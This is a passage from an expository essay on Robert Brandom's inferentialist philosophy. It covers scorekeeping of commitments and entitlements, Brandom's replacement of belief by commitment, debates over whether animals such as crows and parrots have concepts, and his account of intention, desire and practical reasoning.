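6. If Ben is entitled to the claim, she counts his hearers as entitled to repeat it on his authority. As he isn't, Cal gets no right from Ben to say that Wulf is a dog. Cal also loses any right to say that Wulf is a cat that rested only on Ben's earlier word.

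The result for Ben is as follows.

| Ana's score for Ben | Committed to | Entitled to |
|---|---|---|
| Before he says "Wulf is a dog" | cat, mammal | cat, mammal, catches mice |
| After he says it | cat, dog, mammal | none of these |

Ben loses his entitlement to "mammal" even though both of his claims imply it. That entitlement came only from "cat", and "dog" cannot give him a new one while he is not entitled to "dog" itself. Ana could let him keep it if he had a separate reason, such as having seen Wulf drink his mother's milk. The model tracks where an entitlement comes from, not how probable the claim is, so it doesn't matter that Wulf would be a mammal whichever of Ben's claims were true.

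Ana keeps score using the inferences she herself thinks are good. If Ben thought that whales were fish and said that an animal was a whale, she would count him as committed to its being a mammal, while on his own score he would be committed to its being a fish. But she can count Ben as entitled to a claim she disagrees with, since she may think he has good reasons for it even though it is wrong.

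The philosopher John MacFarlane wrote a computer program, *GOGAR* (for "the game of giving and asking for reasons"), that runs a simplified version of this model. It shows how the commitments and entitlements that agents attribute to one another change when someone makes, challenges or disavows an assertion. In the program, all the agents can hear each other, so an entitlement passed on by testimony reaches everyone. In a real conversation, Cal might be out of the room when Ben speaks, and would then gain no entitlement from him.

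A computer can run the model, which shows that the rules, at least in a simplified form, are definite enough to follow mechanically. But no one can apply them until it is settled which claims follow from which and which are incompatible. A programmer can list these relations, whereas Brandom has to explain how people's own practice determines them.

### Challenging a claim

Suppose Cal, who has met Wulf and isn't relying on Ben's word, now says "No, Wulf is a cat". This is both an assertion and a challenge to Ben, who has to give a reason for saying that Wulf is a dog. Ben first takes back his claim that Wulf is a cat, then adds that Wulf barked at him that morning. Ana's score for Ben changes with each move.

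| Move | Ben is committed to | Ben is entitled to |
|---|---|---|
| Cal says "Wulf is a cat" | cat, dog, mammal | none of these |
| Ben withdraws "Wulf is a cat" | dog, mammal | neither, until he answers Cal |
| Ben says "Wulf barked at me this morning" | dog, mammal, barked | dog, mammal, barked, likes walks |

Ben's withdrawal ends the conflict between his own claims but not his conflict with Cal. His remark about barking then gives him a reason for "dog", and "dog" supports "mammal" and "likes walks".

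It is harder to say what Ana should do after the withdrawal if Ben doesn't volunteer a reason. Millson, in *Queries and Assertions in Minimally Discursive Practices*, argues that Brandom's model breaks down in this case. Brandom wants to describe the smallest set of abilities that would count as using a language, and he thinks asserting and inferring are enough. In such a practice, the only way to challenge a claim is to assert something incompatible with it.

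Millson imagines that Jim asserts one thing and Susan challenges him by asserting another. Emma, who is keeping score, takes the two claims to be incompatible and has no reason yet to prefer either, so she treats both speakers as entitled to their claims by default. But the claims count equally against each other, so each removes the other's default entitlement. A challenge has no force if the speaker isn't entitled to make it, so neither has properly challenged the other and neither owes anyone a reason. Millson calls this "justificatory stalemate".

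One of them could break the stalemate by offering a reason, as Ben did. Millson replies that the rules allow this but don't require it. If speakers never have to give reasons, asserting something no longer makes them responsible for justifying it.

Brandom could avoid the stalemate by requiring only that a challenge be proper when the speaker makes it. Both claims had default entitlement at first, so both would count as proper challenges, and Jim and Susan would both owe reasons. People expect roughly this when two speakers flatly contradict each other. Millson's argument therefore shows that Brandom needs to state the rule for challenges more carefully, not that a practice consisting only of assertions must end in stalemate.

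The example also points to a simpler problem. If Cal had never met Wulf, he might have no view on whether Wulf was a dog but want to know how Ben could tell. In a practice consisting only of assertions, Cal could not ask and would have to claim that Wulf was something else instead.

Millson's solution is to add *reason-seeking queries*, such as "How do you know that Wulf is a dog?" Cal asserts nothing by asking this, so Ben cannot treat the question as a rival claim and challenge it in turn. The question commits Ben to answer by justifying what he said. If Cal merely regards Ben as committed to something, Ben can ignore it, but once Cal asks him a question, even silence counts as refusing to answer. Millson concludes that a community could not have either asserting or asking without the other.

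Adding questions would change Brandom's theory fairly little, and he already calls the practice giving and *asking* for reasons. But it would bring back the problem of the child who keeps asking "Why?", because a questioner has no rival claim to defend. So speakers must be able to reject some questions as out of order, and Millson agrees that people must be able to challenge challenges.

### Taking a claim back

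When Ben *disavows* his claim that Wulf is a cat, Ana has to delete it and everything he was committed to only because of it. "Wulf is a mammal" stays, because it also follows from "Wulf is a dog." She then has to work out his entitlements again, because if she only ever removed entitlements that conflicted with something, Ben could never regain one he had lost.

Schaefer (2016) argues that the inferential relations at the centre of Brandom's account make it impossible to recover a lost entitlement. Ben's case looks like a counterexample, since giving up "cat" removed one obstacle and giving a reason removed the other. But people also regain entitlements without giving anything up. In *Articulating Reasons*, Brandom notes that a dry, well-made match will light if struck, but not if it is in a very strong electromagnetic field. If it is also inside a Faraday cage, which shields it from the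 field, it will light. Someone who learns these facts in order loses their entitlement to expect a flame when they learn about the field and regains it when they learn about the cage.

Ana's procedure cannot handle this case if she treats "The match is in a strong field" and "The match will light" as incompatible, because commitment to the first would then rule out entitlement to the second, whatever else the person learned. She would do better to treat the field as a reason against expecting a flame, which the cage can cancel. But she would then need a way to weigh reasons, which is Laurier's question, and the six steps do not provide one. Later formal work addresses inferences that further information can make bad and then good again.

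Ben also cannot disavow "Wulf is a mammal" while he still maintains that Wulf is a dog. If he tries, Ana could say either that he believes Wulf is a mammal, because that follows from what he claims, or that he doesn't, because he would deny it. Brandom therefore distinguishes two senses of "belief".

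## Belief rebuilt as commitment, 1994

The two senses of "belief" conflict in a case like Ben's, and English speakers use both. A friend predicting which shelf Ben will search for a book about Wulf's species will go by what Ben *avows*, or sincerely declares. Someone arguing with Ben may use the other sense and say, "But you do think Wulf is a mammal, because you just told me he's a dog."

Daniel Dennett, another American philosopher, had run into this conflict in 1971. He used the term *intentional system* for anything whose behaviour one can predict by assuming that it has beliefs and desires and acts on them rationally. Suppose a mouse believes that there is a cat to the left and that, if there is, it had better not go left. To predict that the mouse will go right, one has to assume that it draws the conclusion. A perfectly rational system would draw every conclusion and so would believe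 every truth of logic. Real creatures don't, so an observer has to stop attributing some beliefs to them as their failures become apparent.

A second standard, that of avowal, applies to creatures that talk, because speakers normally believe what they say they believe. Dennett held that the concept of belief applies only where both standards are mostly met, so that most beliefs are true and well founded and most avowals are accurate. But someone like Ben has a belief by the standard of rationality that he doesn't have by the standard of avowal.

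Brandom proposes to replace the concept of belief rather than analyse it. An analysis states the conditions under which people correctly use a word, so an accurate analysis of "belief" would reproduce the conflict. Physicists dealt with a similar problem in the everyday idea of heaviness, which doesn't distinguish mass from weight. An astronaut on the moon has the same mass as on Earth but much less weight. Physicists replaced the everyday idea with two concepts instead of deciding which one heaviness really was.

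Brandom replaces belief with the *doxastic commitment*, a commitment to a claim. If Ben says that Pittsburgh is west of Philadelphia, he acknowledges a commitment to that claim. He also has a *consequential* commitment to Philadelphia's being east of Pittsburgh, even if he has never thought about it. His acknowledged commitments correspond to belief in the sense of what he would avow. Adding his consequential commitments gives a broader sense of belief that includes what follows from those claims. Ana, who is keeping score, can record both kinds of commitment without deciding which sense of "belief" is correct.

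Consequential commitments can go far beyond what anyone has in mind. People who accepted the usual axioms of mathematics in 1900 were committed to Fermat's Last Theorem, which nobody could prove until the 1990s. It would be strange to say that they all believed it, and stranger to use the belief to explain anything they did. But a mathematician who accepted the axioms and denied the theorem was mistaken, though no one could yet show it.

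### Inconsistent beliefs

Suppose Ben now drives west out of Pittsburgh to reach Philadelphia, and tells his passenger that Philadelphia lies that way. He has two incompatible commitments, which Brandom compares to incompatible promises. Someone can promise the same car to two friends for the same Saturday. Both promises are real, although the person cannot keep both and should not have made the second. Similarly, Ben can be committed to both claims about Philadelphia but not entitled to both.

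A physical object usually cannot be in two incompatible states at once. A ball that is red all over, for example, cannot also be green all over. So if a belief is a state of a person that causes behaviour, we have to explain how the same person can be in two states that seem to exclude each other. This is hardest to explain on Stalnaker's account, where believing something means being disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if one's beliefs were true. Ben's two beliefs about Philadelphia cannot both be true, so no action would satisfy his desires if they were.

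Inconsistent beliefs do not refute causal accounts. Stalnaker allowed that a person may have several separate belief states, each consistent, which guide different parts of the person's life. Fodor thought of beliefs as sentences stored in the brain, and a brain can store two sentences that contradict each other. Causal theorists have a harder time explaining what is wrong with having inconsistent beliefs, since two stored sentences can cause their separate effects indefinitely. They have to find a standard for judging beliefs somewhere else, perhaps in the biological function of belief, whereas a commitment already includes one.

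### Believing and asserting together

Brandom replaces belief with commitment, but like Davidson he treats neither speech nor belief as more basic than the other. Dummett treated speech as more basic when he described judgment as assertion turned inward, which makes a belief something like a copy of a spoken claim. To explain what asserting is, Brandom has to mention the commitment the speaker takes on, and that commitment is the status he offers in place of belief. To explain how the commitment gets its content, he has to mention what it would be to claim, challenge and defend it.

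A person can also acquire the commitment without saying anything. Someone who sees rain through the window may silently cancel a picnic. They hold a position that they could state and would then have to defend, but they have not rehearsed "It is raining" under their breath, as the copying picture might suggest they had.

The proposal also explains an oddity about the word "believe". Someone who says "I believe that it's raining" is usually talking about the weather, and hearers can object by pointing to a dry street. If the sentence only reported an inner state, as "I have a headache" does, the street would be irrelevant. Brandom can say that the speaker acknowledges a commitment to its raining. This also explains what is wrong with "It's raining, but I don't believe it", a sentence the English philosopher G. E. Moore made famous. Both halves could be true, but the speaker takes on a commitment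 in the first and disowns it in the second.

### Davidson's argument about error

Davidson argued in "Thought and Talk" (1975) that, contrary to what most people think, there are no beliefs without language. His is the best-known argument for this claim, and Brandom builds on it.

Davidson argues first that a creature can believe something only if it understands that it could be mistaken about it. The flower of the hammer orchid resembles a female wasp, and male wasps try to mate with it. An onlooker may call this a mistake, but nothing shows that the wasp treats it as one. For Davidson, the wasp has no false belief about the flower because it does not grasp the difference between how things are and how it takes them to be. Second, he argues that a creature can come to grasp this difference only by interpreting what others say. When someone looking at an orchid says "There's a wasp," an interpreter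 has to make sense of a person who holds true something that is false, and uses the idea of a belief to do so.

Critics have objected that the first step requires too much. A toddler who expects a biscuit in the tin is surprised to find none, but it seems unlikely that the toddler must have thoughts about its own beliefs to expect the biscuit. The second step also has a gap, because Davidson describes one setting in which the idea of error is useful without showing that it could arise only there. For example, a solitary animal might learn to distrust its first impression of a flower.

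Brandom adds an account of what it is to grasp error. When Ana attributes to Ben a commitment that she does not acknowledge herself, she treats him as mistaken, holding him to his claim while refusing to rely on it. She needs no word for belief or error, only the ability to keep score of his commitments separately from her own. This weakens the demand in the first step, because grasping error becomes a practical skill instead of a theory about minds. It also makes Davidson's appeal to other speakers less mysterious, since the skill consists in handling two people's commitments at once. The gap in the second step narrows but remains, because keeping score on others is one way of distinguishing what is so from what someone takes to be so, and Brandom has not ruled out a simpler one.

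### What a dog believes

Norman Malcolm, an American philosopher, described a dog that chases a cat and then barks up the tree where it thinks the cat has gone. On Brandom's account, a neighbour who says that the dog believes the cat is up the tree may be saying something true and useful. The dog does track cats, and the neighbour can use the attribution to predict that it will stay by the tree. But the dog doesn't take part in any practice that would settle which claim it is committed to. The neighbour supplies the words "cat" and "tree", along with all that follows from them in English, so the content attributed depends on the neighbour's language.

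Two of Davidson's other arguments show how much the interpreter supplies. Couto (2022) illustrates them with Fido, a dog who wags his tail when his owner, the President of the United States, comes home. "Fido believes that his owner is home" explains the wagging, but so does "Fido believes that the President is in the White House", and nothing Fido does favours one explanation over the other. Having a belief also requires having related beliefs. To believe that his owner is home, Fido should presumably have beliefs about ownership, and it is doubtful that he does.

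Davidson's readers usually take these arguments to show that animals do not think. Couto argues that they show only that nobody could ever confirm that animals do. Brandom is committed to a stronger conclusion than Couto's, because on his account content comes from a practice of making and defending claims. An animal outside any such practice has no precise content for a better interpreter to discover. Fido's state, for example, is no more about the owner *as owner* than about the owner *as President*.

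Infants are a harder problem for this view than dogs, because they grow up to have beliefs. Davidson denied that a week-old baby thinks. Nelson (2024), in *The Nonlinguistic Mind*, argues that if acquiring concepts required language, nobody could acquire any. A child would apparently need some understanding already in order to learn a language.

Brandom has a partial answer, because attributing comes first in his account. When a small child says "doggie", adults treat the child as having made a claim, replying "Yes, and he's hungry" or "No, that's a cat" long before the child can justify anything. At first the child only responds reliably to dogs, which requires no concepts, and gradually learns to do what the adults already expect. This avoids the circle, but it leaves no sharp point at which the child's first real belief appears. People also talk to parrots this way, so the difference between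 child and parrot must lie in what the child goes on to do.

### Crows, parrots and sameness

Brandom's conclusion about animals follows from his theory, and Nelson complains that Brandom reached it without looking at what animals can do. The *relational matching* experiment seems particularly well suited to testing that conclusion. In it, an animal has to notice that two pairs of things stand in the same relation even though the things themselves differ. Shown AA, it should choose BB over EF, and shown CD, it should choose EF over BB. Chimpanzees taught to use symbols were the first animals to show evidence of such reasoning, which led some psychologists to think that only animals with a symbol system could do it.

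In *Crows Spontaneously Exhibit Analogical Reasoning* (2015), Smirnova, Zorina and colleagues tested two hooded crows that had learned no symbols. They first trained the birds to match cards by colour, shape and number of items. On each trial, a sample card lay between two cups, each covered by a card. The crow uncovered a cup and found mealworms if that cup's card matched the sample.

The researchers then introduced cards with two shapes on each. Each session had 36 identity trials, in which one choice repeated the feature being tested, and 12 relational trials, in which neither choice did. In a relational trial, the sample might show two circles of equal size, while one choice showed two squares of equal size and the other showed a large square beside a small one. The crow got food whichever cup it chose on these trials, so it could not learn the answer from the rewards. There were eight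 sessions each for size, shape and colour. A crow that guessed would have been right half the time.

| Correct relational choices | Crow 1, first session | Crow 1, all eight | Crow 2, first session | Crow 2, all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 75.0% | 72.9% | 91.7% | 76.0% |
| Shape | 91.7% | 74.0% | 75.0% | 77.1% |
| Colour | 58.3% | 61.5% | 75.0% | 71.9% |

The first sessions matter most because the identity trials rewarded choices that also fitted the relational rule, so they might have taught the crows that rule over time. Across the three first sessions, the crows chose correctly on 56 of 72 relational trials (77.8%), slightly better than their 72.7% on identity trials. Their accuracy did not change significantly over the eight sessions.

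In *Analogical reasoning in amazons*, Obozova, Smirnova and colleagues reported a similar result in the same year for two young orange-winged amazon parrots. The parrots needed 1,152 and 1,876 trials of identity training before testing, and then matched relations without being trained to do so. In *How do crows and parrots come to spontaneously perceive relations-between-relations?*, Smirnova, Obozova and colleagues later suggested that such varied identity training may be critical to the birds' success.

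The crow study had only four birds, and it has its critics. Dymond and Stewart (2016), in *Relational and Analogical Reasoning in Comparative Cognition*, point out that an experimenter ran the trials by hand behind a screen and judged the crow's choices by sound, with no second observer to check. They also suggest that the crows might have heard or smelled the worms, which could have helped on the identity trials but hardly on the relational ones, where both cups held worms. Their more important point, from the psychologist Jennifer Vonk, is that the crows may have seen each card as a single pattern. A bird could then succeed on the colour trials by matching one one-coloured card to another, without comparing the two shapes on either card.

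### Do the birds have the concept *same*?

Nelson argues that the birds do have concepts, and takes the argument from Sellars, one of Brandom's heroes. Sellars thought that animals represent their surroundings by *picturing*, which works roughly like a map, in which the features and arrangement of the marks correspond to those of the things they represent. He imagined a language, Jumblese, that works entirely this way. A speaker could write a thing's name in bold to convey that it is red, and put one name above another to convey that the first thing is on top of the second.

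An animal could match by size using pictures alone, such as bold marks for large shapes. Sameness is harder to picture. The animal might put two marks close together when the shapes are the same and far apart when they differ, but then it couldn't use the space between marks to represent distance. Sameness also holds only in some respect. Someone who is handed a pack of cards and asked "Are these the same?" cannot answer without knowing whether the question is about suit, colour or being cards. Nelson concludes that *same* and *different* apply to properties of things, not to the things themselves, and cannot be pictured. For Sellars, whatever is not picturing belongs to the domain of concepts and reasons, so the birds have concepts without having language.

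Brandom can accept the experimental results and reject this conclusion. He does not need Sellars's division, because he thinks a response can be sensitive to something very abstract and still be merely reliable. An engineer could build a device that compares the two shapes on each card, gives one signal if they match and another if they differ, and then picks the card whose signal agrees with the sample's. It would pass every relational trial. The crows did something more impressive, since they applied an earlier lesson to a new kind of problem without anyone building in the answer. But that concerns how they acquired the ability, and does not show that a crow treats "these are the same" as a reason for anything, or as ruling out "these are different".

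A different kind of evidence would help Brandom more. A child who hears that Mr X is taller than Mr Y can usually say who is smaller without having seen either. Dymond and Stewart describe a 1982 experiment in which researchers taught rhesus monkeys, baboons and five-year-old children to choose certain colours when they saw certain line orientations. Only the children could then do the task in reverse, choosing the right line orientation when they saw a colour. Other researchers found similar failures in chimpanzees. One sea lion seems to have succeeded, but as of 2016 nobody had repeated the result.

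This fits the idea that animals lack the inferences that give claims their content, but Brandom cannot rely on it to make his case. Even if every crow learned to reverse such pairings, he would still want to know whether any crow held another to the result. His view is therefore hard to test with cards and mealworms, because the relevant evidence has to come from how animals treat one another.

Nelson offers the example of chimpanzees, which give pant grunts to higher-ranking chimpanzees as a sign of submission. A grunt lets others draw conclusions about the animal's place in the hierarchy, and they can hold the animal responsible if it later behaves otherwise. This looks much like undertaking a commitment. Brandom could reply that grunting is less like making a claim than like taking the queen's shilling, which changes a recruit's status without stating anything. To show that a grunt expresses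 the claim "I rank below you", one would need evidence that chimpanzees treat that claim as following from some things and incompatible with others, and that they can challenge it. The reply is fair, but it concedes to Nelson that simple commitments may exist without language. Brandom's line then separates those commitments from doxastic ones, rather than animals with norms from animals without them.

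### Beliefs that nobody hears about

People have many beliefs that they never express. Suppose Carl thinks that his employer is a fraud, but he has told no one and would deny it if asked. He seems to have done nothing that would entitle others to attribute this commitment to him, so on Brandom's definition he has not undertaken it.

Even when Carl hides his belief, his actions will often give others grounds for attributing it to him, as when a colleague learns that he has quietly sold his shares in the company. Brandom can also count a disposition to avow a belief as a way of acknowledging it, which covers the many dull beliefs that people would state if asked. This does not cover Carl, who is disposed to lie. One could say that he would avow the belief if he were sincere, but being sincere normally means saying what one believes, so this reply would bring back the notion of belief that Brandom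 set out to replace.

Brandom can answer that Carl keeps score on himself too. When Carl lies, he entitles his hearers to attribute one commitment to him, but he attributes another to himself and reasons from it when deciding what to do with his shares. This describes the case well, but it depends a good deal on what goes on privately in Carl. It also revives Laurier's complaint that acknowledging a claim already involves having a thought with a content. Brandom has to reply that Carl could not keep score privately if he had never learned to do so in public. That is plausible as an account of how people acquire the ability, but it leaves open whether the private acknowledgements they can then make differ much from what everyone else calls beliefs.

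### How commitments can cause anything

Carl sold his shares *because* he thought his employer was a fraud, and "because" seems to name a cause. But a normative status is an odd sort of cause. The mathematicians of 1900 were committed to Fermat's Last Theorem, but this commitment had no effect on what anyone wrote.

In Brandom's account, attitudes rather than statuses have causal effects. Acknowledging a commitment is something a person does or is disposed to do, so it can have effects like any other event or disposition. People who have learned the practice reliably draw conclusions from the commitments they acknowledge and act on them. Acknowledged commitments therefore help explain what Carl does, while consequential ones determine what else his critics may hold him to.

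Brandom's theory is closer to causal theories than it first appears. He calls it "broadly, a form of functionalism", since it explains the content of a belief by its role. Most functionalists define that role by what typically causes a state and what the state typically causes, whereas Brandom defines it by what entitles someone to a commitment and what the commitment obliges them to accept. These roles can differ because people often fail to draw the conclusions they ought to draw. Suppose Ben regularly infers from "Philadelphia is east of Pittsburgh" that he should drive west from Pittsburgh to reach Philadelphia. On a purely causal account, there is some reason to think he means something unusual by "east". Brandom can say that Ben means the same thing as everyone else but keeps drawing the wrong conclusion.

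The replacement leaves a smaller version of the old problem. Suppose Dora sincerely says that the lift in her building is safe, and argues for it well, but always takes the stairs and sweats if someone persuades her to ride. She acknowledges in words a commitment to the lift's being safe, but her behaviour suggests that she acknowledges the opposite. Ana can record both commitments and add that Dora is not entitled to both. But if acknowledgement is supposed to explain behaviour, Ana needs to know which commitment will guide Dora's next choice, and she can learn that only from Dora's habits. The distinction between acknowledged and consequential commitments doesn't help, because neither of Dora's commitments is a consequence of the other.

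## Intention and desire rebuilt, 1994 to 1998

Dora takes the stairs on purpose, so a theory that replaces her beliefs with commitments must also explain what it is to intend something and then do it. *Action, Norms, and Practical Reasoning* (Brandom 1998) gives a short version of the account Brandom first published in chapter 4 of *Making It Explicit*. A person with a doxastic commitment takes something to be true. The account adds *practical commitments*, which bind a person to make something true. Acknowledging a doxastic commitment corresponds to believing, and acknowledging a practical commitment corresponds to intending. Brandom starts from belief and intention and explains desire afterwards, whereas most philosophers of action start from belief and desire.

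An intention has a content because it can succeed or fail. Someone who intends to put a ball through a hoop has to know what would count as the ball going through, and that the ball went through is something a person could claim. Brandom therefore thinks that one can explain claiming without mentioning action, but cannot explain intentional action without mentioning claims.

Intentions also have consequences and can be incompatible with one another. If Ana intends to catch the eight o'clock train and the station is half an hour away, she is committed to leaving by half past seven. She cannot also be entitled to intend to eat breakfast at home at eight. Scorekeepers may infer people's beliefs from their intentional actions as well as from their words. If Ben sees Ana running down the road with a suitcase, he can infer that she believes the train is about to leave.

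Brandom models intending on claiming rather than promising. Ana's intention to catch the train is not a commitment to anyone in particular, and she can drop it essentially without penalty. If she had promised to meet Ben on the platform, breaking the promise would wrong him. A person can also intend something for no good reason, just as they can claim something without being entitled to. In Laurier's example, the person who plans to kill a neighbour has a practical commitment but is not entitled to it.

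### Acting as the reverse of perceiving

A driver sees a red light and presses the brake. The light causes the driver to acknowledge a commitment to the claim that it is red, and acknowledging a further commitment, to brake, causes the driver to press the pedal. Brandom calls the first step a discursive *entry* and the last a discursive *exit*. Both depend on dispositions that training has made reliable, and only the steps between them are inferences.

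Agents, like perceivers, are reliable only within limits. Most people can tell red from green in daylight but not in the dark. Most people can raise an arm whenever they intend to, but few can hit the bullseye whenever they intend to. Kant defined a rational will as the capacity to derive actions from one's conception of a law. Brandom replaces "conception of a law" with "acknowledgment of a commitment" and concludes that such a will is no more mysterious than the ability to notice red things.

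Davidson had already described a case that is a problem for any account that defines intentional actions as those with the right mental causes. A climber is holding another man on a rope and wants to be rid of the weight. The thought of letting go so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His state of mind caused the movement he was thinking of, but he didn't let go intentionally. Brandom can answer that an intentional action has to come from a reliable disposition to do what one has acknowledged a commitment to do, and that a nervous slip does not. This answer works for an ordinary climber, but one whose nerves loosened his grip every time he decided to let go would have a reliable disposition of a sort. Brandom would then have to say what makes a disposition the right one.

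Some intentions come before the action and others are part of it. On Monday Ana may form the *prior intention* to phone her sister on Friday, and any Friday call to her sister would fulfil it. A swimmer on the edge of a pool who thinks "I shall jump now" has an *intention in action*, which concerns this particular jump, and jumping may itself be the swimmer's way of acknowledging the commitment. In a reliable agent, prior intentions turn into intentions in action when the time comes. Brandom takes this account from Sellars, who called intentions in action "volitions". He warns that treating a volition as a small inner act of trying that cannot fail would repeat the mistake of treating "it seems red to me" as a small piece of knowledge that cannot be wrong.

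People often do things that they did not intend. When Brandom included *Action, Norms, and Practical Reasoning* in *Articulating Reasons* (2000), he added Davidson's example of someone who turns on the lights and thereby alerts a burglar. Alerting the burglar is something the person does, because it is the same event as turning on the lights, which was intentional. One way to identify the description under which an action is intentional is to find the one that appears as the conclusion of the agent's reasoning.

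This leaves open how far an agent must answer for the other descriptions. Brandom returned to the question in *A Spirit of Trust* (2019), his book on Hegel, where he discusses Hegel's claim that only hindsight can determine what an intention was. Levine objects, in *Brandom on Hegel and the Retrospective Determination of Intention*, that Brandom cannot separate the consequences an agent should have foreseen from those that were pure accident. The distinction matters in the burglar's case, since a householder who had just heard footsteps downstairs would have less of an excuse.

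### Is a desire a missing premise?

Someone who reasons "It is raining, so I shall open my umbrella" does not mention wanting anything. According to a tradition that goes back to David Hume, this reasoning is incomplete, because no belief can move a person to act without a desire. Davidson gave the tradition its best-known modern form in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963). He held that the reason for an action consists of a belief and a *pro-attitude*, his general term for wanting, preferring, valuing and the like. On this view the umbrella reasoning is an *enthymeme*, an argument with an unstated premise, in this case "I want to stay dry."

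Davidson at first did not treat intentions as separate states. He later treated them as judgments that an action is desirable or ought to be done. Brandom thinks this makes the account circular, because Davidson does not say what "desirable" and "ought" mean.

Brandom instead treats the umbrella inference as a material inference, which is good without an added premise, like the inference from rain to wet streets.

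A Humean has an obvious reply, which is that the inference fails for anyone who does not want to stay dry. Brandom thinks this misdescribes the case. What spoils the inference is a *contrary* desire, such as the wish to sing and dance in the rain like Gene Kelly. That would show that a desire to stay dry was a premise all along only if good inferences always stayed good when someone added a premise. Logicians call inferences of that kind *monotonic*. Proofs in mathematics are monotonic, but everyday reasoning is not, as Brandom shows by extending the example of the match:

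1. If I strike this dry, well-made match, it will light.
2. If I strike it in a very strong electromagnetic field, it will not light.
3. If I strike it in that field but inside a Faraday cage, it will light.
4. If I strike it in the field, inside the cage, in a room without oxygen, it will not light.

The series could go on, with each inference good until the next condition is added to its premises. But nobody who strikes a match in a kitchen is silently assuming that there is no electromagnetic field, that any field comes with a cage, and so on. The first inference is good even though further facts could make it bad. The step from rain to umbrella can likewise be good even though the wish to get wet would make it bad.

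Brandom doubts that adding "other things being equal" would make the first inference monotonic. No one can list everything that has to be equal, because there is no definite set of such conditions, and a general description such as "unless something interferes" reduces the claim to saying that the match will light except when it doesn't. He thinks that people use the phrase to admit that an inference is defeasible, and that it cannot remove the defeasibility.

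The argument refutes one reason for thinking that desire is a hidden premise, but it does not prove that desire isn't one. Brandom claims only that nobody is forced to supply the extra premise. Humeans can also argue that people with the same beliefs sometimes act differently. Ana and Gene Kelly both believe that it is raining and that umbrellas keep people dry, but she opens hers and he closes his. Something other than belief must therefore explain the difference, and desire is the natural candidate. Brandom has to say that they endorse different inferences, and a Humean may suspect that this is just another way of saying that they want different things.

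Brandom has a better argument, based on Lewis Carroll's puzzle. Suppose Ana does add the premise "I want to stay dry." She still has to infer "I shall open my umbrella" from that premise and the fact that only her umbrella will keep her dry. If that step needs a further desire to do whatever satisfies her desires, the next step will need another. At some point she must go from premises to an intention without adding another desire, so Humeans cannot object to such steps in principle.

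The dissertation *Inferentialism and Practical Reason* argues that reasoning from facts, such as that it is raining, is neither more nor less fundamental than reasoning from one's own practical attitudes. On that view, Ana may reason in either way, and it is a mistake to ask which of the two arguments is the complete one.

### Umbrellas, neckties and gossip

If "I want to stay dry" is not a premise of the umbrella inference, Brandom has to explain what people use the sentence for. He thinks "if" lets speakers state which inferences they already treat as good, and that "want", "is required to" and "ought" work in the same way for inferences that end in an intention. He compares three such inferences.

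| Inference | Word for the pattern | Who may draw the inference |
|---|---|---|
| Only opening my umbrella will keep me dry, so I shall open it. | "want" or "prefer" | anyone who has this preference |
| I am a bank employee going to work, so I shall wear a necktie. | "is required to" | any bank employee |
| Repeating the gossip would harm someone and do no good, so I shall not repeat it. | "ought not" | anyone at all |

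In Brandom's special use of "shall", a speaker who says "I shall open my umbrella" acknowledges a practical commitment, whereas "I will open my umbrella" would be a prediction about oneself.

In the umbrella case, a scorekeeper who accepts Ana's inference will also accept others from her. If only standing under an awning would keep her dry, she may conclude that she shall stand there, and if only staying in the car would, that she shall stay in the car. To treat all these inferences as good when Ana makes them is to attribute to her a preference for staying dry. Saying "Ana wants to stay dry" makes that attribution explicit. The same inferences may be bad when Gene Kelly makes them, so the attribution to Ana implies nothing about him.

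The necktie inference follows a different pattern, since it does not come with related inferences about other means to the same end. A bank employee may also have reason to comb their hair or to leave a clown costume at home, but those reasons come from other rules of the job. The necktie inference also depends on the person's position, whatever the person wants or believes. If the bank has hired Carl but he has not yet opened the letter, a scorekeeper who knows this will say that Carl has a reason to wear a necktie on Monday, although Carl does not know it yet. In the gossip case, the scorekeeper takes the inference to be good for everyone, whatever their position.

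Brandom accepts all three patterns and thinks there are others, but he objects that philosophers have tried to reduce them all to one. The Humean models every reason on the umbrella example, and so thinks that even a bank employee who knows the rule about neckties has no reason to wear one without some desire, such as to keep the job. The strict Kantian models every reason on the gossip example, and so denies that merely wanting to stay dry could be a reason for anything. In the *Articulating Reasons* version, Brandom adds that people who treat rational choice theory as a general theory of reasons rely on a mistaken philosophy of logic, because they assume that a good argument must state everything that could spoil it.

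### Does "want" work like "if"?

White (2003), in *Brandom on practical reason*, argues that the comparison between "want" and "if" fails because words such as "want" have the wrong grammar for making inferences explicit, and other words already do this. "If" joins two sentences, so "If it is raining, the streets will be wet" mentions both the premise and the conclusion. "I want to stay dry" mentions neither part of the inference from "It is raining" to "I shall open my umbrella." White proposes that logical words can make practical inferences explicit just as they do theoretical ones, as in "If it is raining, I shall open my umbrella."

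Brandom could say that this sentence covers one inference, whereas "I want to stay dry" covers the umbrella, the awning, the car and any other means. But someone can cover them all without "want" by saying "Whenever only one course of action will keep me dry, I shall take it." So White seems to be right that practical reasoners could do without a special vocabulary for the purpose. Brandom can still hold that "want" is a convenient abbreviation for the longer sentence. This preserves his account of what wanting is but makes the word less like "if".

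White also objects that the account draws an implausible distinction between what follows from desires and what follows from intentions. People seem to reason from "I want to stay dry" to taking an umbrella in much the same way as they do from "I intend to stay dry". But for Brandom, the intention is a commitment from which other commitments follow, while the desire only marks the inference as a good one.

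Desire and intention surely differ in some way. Ana may want to go to a wedding and a football match that take place at the same time, and there is nothing wrong with that, but it would be a mistake to intend to go to both. *Desires in Practical Reasoning* (2006) explains this by comparing plans with explanations. A good plan satisfies some of the agent's important ends and rules out as few of the others as it can, so a rational person will often have to leave a desire unsatisfied. This also explains why the step from a desired end to the necessary means is defeasible. The explanation treats desires as things to take into account in making a plan, which is closer to what Humeans had in mind, and it does not need Brandom's claim that desires are endorsements of inferences.

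### Acting without a reason, and against one

Davidson wrote that anyone who acts with an intention acts for a reason. Brandom disagrees, because he separates commitment from entitlement. Someone who kicks a can down the street on a whim is *acting intentionally*, since kicking it acknowledges a practical commitment, but may have no reason to kick it. As the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe pointed out, saying "I just wanted to, that's all" does not give a reason.

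Someone who is entitled to the commitment is *acting with reasons*. The agent can show this entitlement by producing a good piece of practical reasoning afterwards, even without having gone through it at the time. Suppose Carl, now working at the bank, puts on a necktie because he has lost a bet. The bank's rule gives him a good reason to wear one, but it is not why he does. To be *acting for reasons*, he would have to form the intention because he had reasoned properly from the rule, in which case the reason would also be a cause.

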